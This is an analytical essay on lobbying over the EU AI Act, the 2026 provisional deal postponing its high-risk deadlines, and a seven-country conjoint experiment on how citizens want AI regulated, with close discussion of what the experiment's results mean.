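Even a perfect measure of preferences would not show who got what they wanted, and the study leaves that question to later research. Corporate Europe Observatory has tried to answer it. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to argue that large technology companies had privileged access to senior policy-makers in the final stages. A 2024 follow-up adds the European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha to the companies that, in the group's view, undermined the Act. But the group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and access is easier to document than influence. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the final Act imposes duties on general-purpose models. Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* takes a more promising approach by tracing the protection of fundamental rights through the legislative process to find what strengthened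 or weakened it in the final text.

### Lundgren's writing for Swedish policy-makers

Lundgren and Tallberg (2024) presented the results in Swedish for the policy institute SIEPS in *AI-reglering i Europeiska unionen*. They left out the finding about national AI sectors and paid more attention to where the groups agree. Businesses and the other groups both put discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights among their greatest worries. Their views were closest on discrimination, so Lundgren and Tallberg expect a common position to be easiest there. More concerned respondents also tended to want stricter rules (correlation 0.70). The Swedish respondents were in the middle on concern and leaned towards rules that favour innovation, though differences between countries were small.

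The report advises policy-makers to balance the two sides, because the law probably needs the support of both to be effective and legitimate. Legitimacy here seems to mean acceptance by organized groups, which is closer to the sociological sense of the word than to a right to rule. The report does not explain how to strike the balance, and ends by asking how policy-makers can give business the room it wants to innovate while also reducing the risks that worry the other side.

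They also see a chance that the Act will become a model abroad. Tallberg and Lundgren had already written about this in an op-ed in the newspaper Dagens Industri on 1 November 2023, which Lundgren lists under a title that translates as "How the EU can shape the global regulation of AI". Such influence also depends on whether the EU keeps to its rules. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warned that a turn towards deregulation was endangering the EU's credibility in setting norms.

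### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone some of its provisions. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) traces the proposal to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on Enrico Letta's report on the single market and Mario Draghi's report on Europe's competitiveness.

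The executives had also cited competitiveness in 2023, so the official reason matches what business wanted. This match does not show which companies asked for the delay, or whether the Commission would have proposed it without them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also points to a practical reason, which is slow progress on the technical standards and guidelines meant to help companies comply. The evidence that business pressure caused these changes is therefore weaker than the evidence of lobbying over the original Act.

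Parliament and the Council soon agreed on a postponement but not on how the Act should overlap with other laws. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that twelve hours of talks on 28 and 29 April 2026 ended without a deal. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted products such as machinery and medical devices to follow the rules for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several member states objected. A manufacturer may object to two sets of rules without wanting less safety, so the dispute was not simply between innovation and protection. One part of the package would have made the Act stricter by banning AI apps that produce fake nude images of people.

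The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, which Parliament and the Council still had to adopt formally. *EU lawmakers strike provisional deal to soften AI Act* (2026) reports that it moved the deadline for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Companies gained time, but perhaps not the predictability that Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith thought technology firms wanted. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia doubted that the rules were now settled.

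## How citizens in seven countries want AI to be governed

*Governing Artificial Intelligence: Public Preferences and Regulatory Options*, which Lundgren and Tallberg published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States had to choose between ways of regulating AI. Organizations in the AI Act consultation did not have to make such choices and could call every requirement very important. On average, people preferred rules that protect safety to rules that promote innovation, rules from governments to rules from technology firms, and international rules to national ones. Only the preference for safety was strong overall, and it was weak in China and India.

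### How the experiment worked

The survey company Dynata questioned at least 2,000 members of its online panels in each country in December 2025. Respondents first said whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a risk, how predictable they thought its consequences were, and whether it needed regulation. The average answer on regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with country averages ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

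Then came a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features:

- **Aim:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Authority:** government authorities or technology firms develop the rules.
- **Level:** the rules apply nationally or internationally.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A respondent might have to choose between international safety rules written by technology firms and national innovation rules written by the government. Someone who wants safety but distrusts firms would have to decide whether the rules' aim matters more than who writes them.

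A short text before each set of pairs gave arguments on both sides. The workplace text mentioned productivity and growth, but also lost jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg included these texts partly because "innovation" might otherwise sound more abstract than "safety". Safety may also have an advantage that the texts cannot remove, because many people may think of protection as the normal purpose of regulation.

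### What a 12-point gap means

The main results are marginal means, which are the shares of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over all the other features. Respondents chose about 56 percent of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44 percent of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 points in the regression table. If the aim made no difference, both figures would be 50 percent.

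This gap understates how often people chose safety over a different aim. When both proposals in a pair aim at safety, respondents choose exactly half of the safety proposals whatever they think, which moves the marginal mean towards 50.

The size of the effect depends on how the pairs were drawn. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one. Each proposal therefore had seven possible opponents, of which three shared its aim and four did not. If p is the share of respondents who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

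56.25 = (3/7) × 50 + (4/7) × p

This gives a p of about 61, meaning that when people could choose between the two aims, they picked safety about 61 percent of the time and innovation 39 percent, a gap of about 22 points. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes between measuring what people prefer and measuring how a feature affects which option they select. The 22-point gap is closer to a measure of preference, while the 12 points describe the effect on selection.

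This does not mean that 61 percent of people prefer safety. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average effect in a conjoint experiment can even point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because people with strong views affect it more. Suppose four people in ten always choose safety. The other six mildly prefer innovation but care more about the authority and the level, so they choose based on the aim only when the two proposals match on both. That happens in a quarter of the pairs with different aims. In the other three quarters, they pick safety half the time, by chance. Safety then wins 62.5 percent of the choices, although most people prefer innovation.

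*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences, and strong views often do count for more in politics. Nothing suggests, either, that the real respondents were divided as in the example. Americans also gave a similar answer when asked directly. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which most registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

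### The weaker preferences

The gaps on authority and level are both about 2.9 points, roughly a quarter of the gap on aim. By the same calculation, people chose government over firms, and international over national rules, in only about 52 or 53 percent of the pairs that offered those choices.

The preference for government also varied over the course of the survey. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of pairs than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the overall gap is 2.9 points, the gap in the first set must have been only about half a point. The preference for safety hardly changed from one set to the next. People may have needed practice to form a view on who should write the rules, or the repeated choices may have produced that view. Lundgren and Tallberg answer that the overall results average over every order. This keeps the order from distorting comparisons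 between the three areas, but it does not show whether the earlier or later answers are closer to what people think outside a survey.

Two other checks are more reassuring. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8 percent of the time, a bias almost as large as the effect of safety. But each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so the bias makes the results noisier without favouring any feature. Only 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding test of whether they read the questions to the end, but their preferences were slightly stronger than those of the whole sample.

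### Where the countries differ

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned towards firms or national rules, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
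| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The safety results for China (p = 0.072) and India narrowly miss significance. Both become significant without the survey weights, which correct for groups that are rare in the sample. In India, where few people with little education took part, one respondent could count as much as 17 average ones. But the size of the gaps matters more than the significance test. Even if the Chinese preference for safety is real, it is about a seventeenth as large as the British one.

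Chinese respondents were the most likely to agree that AI needs regulation, yet they cared least about whether it should serve safety or innovation. They cared more about who made the rules, and wanted this to be the government and their own country. Some may have been reluctant to choose against the government even in an anonymous survey.

Optimism about AI may explain part of the pattern on safety. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China (GZERO Media 2026). Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most optimistic. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity.

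The Brazilian preference for firms is small and comes from responses about AI in the workplace. Neither Brazilians nor South Africans leaned towards firms in policing or warfare. The experiment covered only who should develop the rules, and Brazilians who want firms to write them may still want the state to enforce them. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports a survey of 6,961 people in six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and the United States. Respondents opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe.

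### Areas, beliefs and social position

The preference for safety was about as strong in the workplace (12.1 points) and policing (11.8) as in warfare (13.7). The other two preferences varied more. Whether governments or firms wrote the rules made almost no difference in the workplace (0.6 points), but in policing citizens favoured government by 4.6 points. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare (5.0 points, against 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing), which makes sense because one country's rules cannot restrain another country's army.

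The ranking of the eight possible proposals was nearly the same in all three areas. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the areas to find out whether people favour one set of rules for all uses of AI or separate rules for each. The result suggests that citizens would accept the same general approach in every area, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask them whether a single law should cover all uses.

Beliefs about AI mattered more than ideology. The preference for safety was much stronger among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. It was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to harm them personally. People who support international cooperation favoured international rules, while those who put national sovereignty first had almost no preference about the level at which rules are made.

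Lundgren and Tallberg also predicted that left-leaning respondents would favour government over firms more than right-leaning ones would, but they found only a modest difference. Trust in technology companies weakened the preference for government but did not reverse it. It is a little surprising that respondents still preferred government to write the rules, because they generally trusted technology companies more than their own government.

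The researchers also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government 8.6 points stronger. If policy-makers resemble this group, they may underestimate how much other people care about safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg had not registered this analysis in advance, and it pools the seven countries. In the Indian sample 48 percent had a high income, compared with 13 percent in the German, British and American samples, so part of the gap may be between countries rather than classes.

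### Are governments out of step with citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between the main approaches to regulating AI and what citizens want. They divide it into three parts. Major powers follow different models, several of these models depart from public preferences, and short-term incentives for innovation conflict with long-term concern about risk. The experiment provides evidence mainly on the second part, the only one directly about citizens' preferences.

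To support it, they estimate how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals. People would choose international safety rules made by governments most often, about 59 percent of the time, and national innovation rules made by firms least often, about 41 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg see the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles as close to the most popular model, and US reliance on self-regulation as close to the least popular. The G7's Hiroshima process has the aim and level that citizens prefer, but leaves compliance to companies. They did not register this analysis in advance either.

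The claim fits the United States best. Americans chose safety by a wide margin, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 41 percent expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27 percent expected it to go too far. Their support for government authority is much less certain. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. A government that protected people's safety through industry standards would satisfy the preference for safety, which is the stronger of the two.

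The experiment gives little evidence of misalignment in China. Chinese respondents wanted national rules made by the government and had almost no preference about the rules' aim. Therefore, in neither of the two leading AI powers does the public prefer international rules, although an effective global agreement would need both countries. This doesn't show in the seven-country average, which gives South Africa about as much weight as China.

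People who prefer national rules may still accept international ones. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covered 47 countries, including all seven in the experiment, and asked about each kind of regulation separately. Overall, 76 percent agreed that international law should regulate AI, 69 percent that government or existing regulators should, and 65 percent that the industry should. Support for international law was at least 60 percent in every country. Chinese and American opinion therefore does not rule out an international agreement, even if it gives leaders little reason to seek one.

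The difference between accepting and preferring also weakens the charge of misalignment. When Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents rated the proposals one at a time, the least popular model still averaged about 4.5 out of 7 and the most popular about 4.8. A score of 4 means neither support nor opposition, so on average people mildly supported even the model that resembles American policy. Lundgren and Tallberg consider respondents' choices between proposals more informative because people in different countries use rating scales differently, and Chinese respondents rated everything higher. That is a good reason not to compare ratings between countries, but a weaker reason to ignore how close the models' ratings are, since strong opposition from many people would have lowered a model's average.

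The models also match real policies only loosely. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima process are voluntary, but the experiment did not vary whether rules were binding. EU policy is changing as well. AlgoSoc counts 62 mentions of innovation in the Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan of 2025, and the EU has since agreed to delay parts of the AI Act. If citizens want safety first, the gap between policy and public opinion may now be growing in the EU, which Lundgren and Tallberg treat as the place where that gap is smallest. German respondents, the only EU citizens in the experiment, had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

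Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that using three features with two versions each simplifies the choice, but say that these are the most disputed features and that more would have confused respondents. The most important omission is that respondents were not told how many jobs or medical advances might be lost under stricter rules, and people may be less willing to accept such losses than to choose "safety" in a survey. In an earlier conjoint experiment in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China, Ehret found that the economic effects of AI systems strongly influenced whether people wanted to restrict them.

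Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to last, while others may meet resistance. They base this on earlier research about legitimacy, meaning people's belief in an institution's right to rule. Their own respondents made hypothetical choices and did not have to obey, vote on or protest against a rule. Trust in a regulator may also have little to do with its rules. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report on a Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The answers closely followed people's general opinion of each power, so the EU's lead may not reflect support for its stricter approach.

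Lundgren and Tallberg write that perceived risk shapes preferences, and they expect preferences to change as AI develops. The experiment randomized the proposals but not people's beliefs about risk, so those who fear AI may favour safety for other reasons, such as being more cautious in general. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent, but the share who thought it needed regulation stayed at 71 percent. These figures are a reason to doubt that greater fear of AI will automatically increase the demand for rules, although wanting regulation is not the same as putting safety before innovation.
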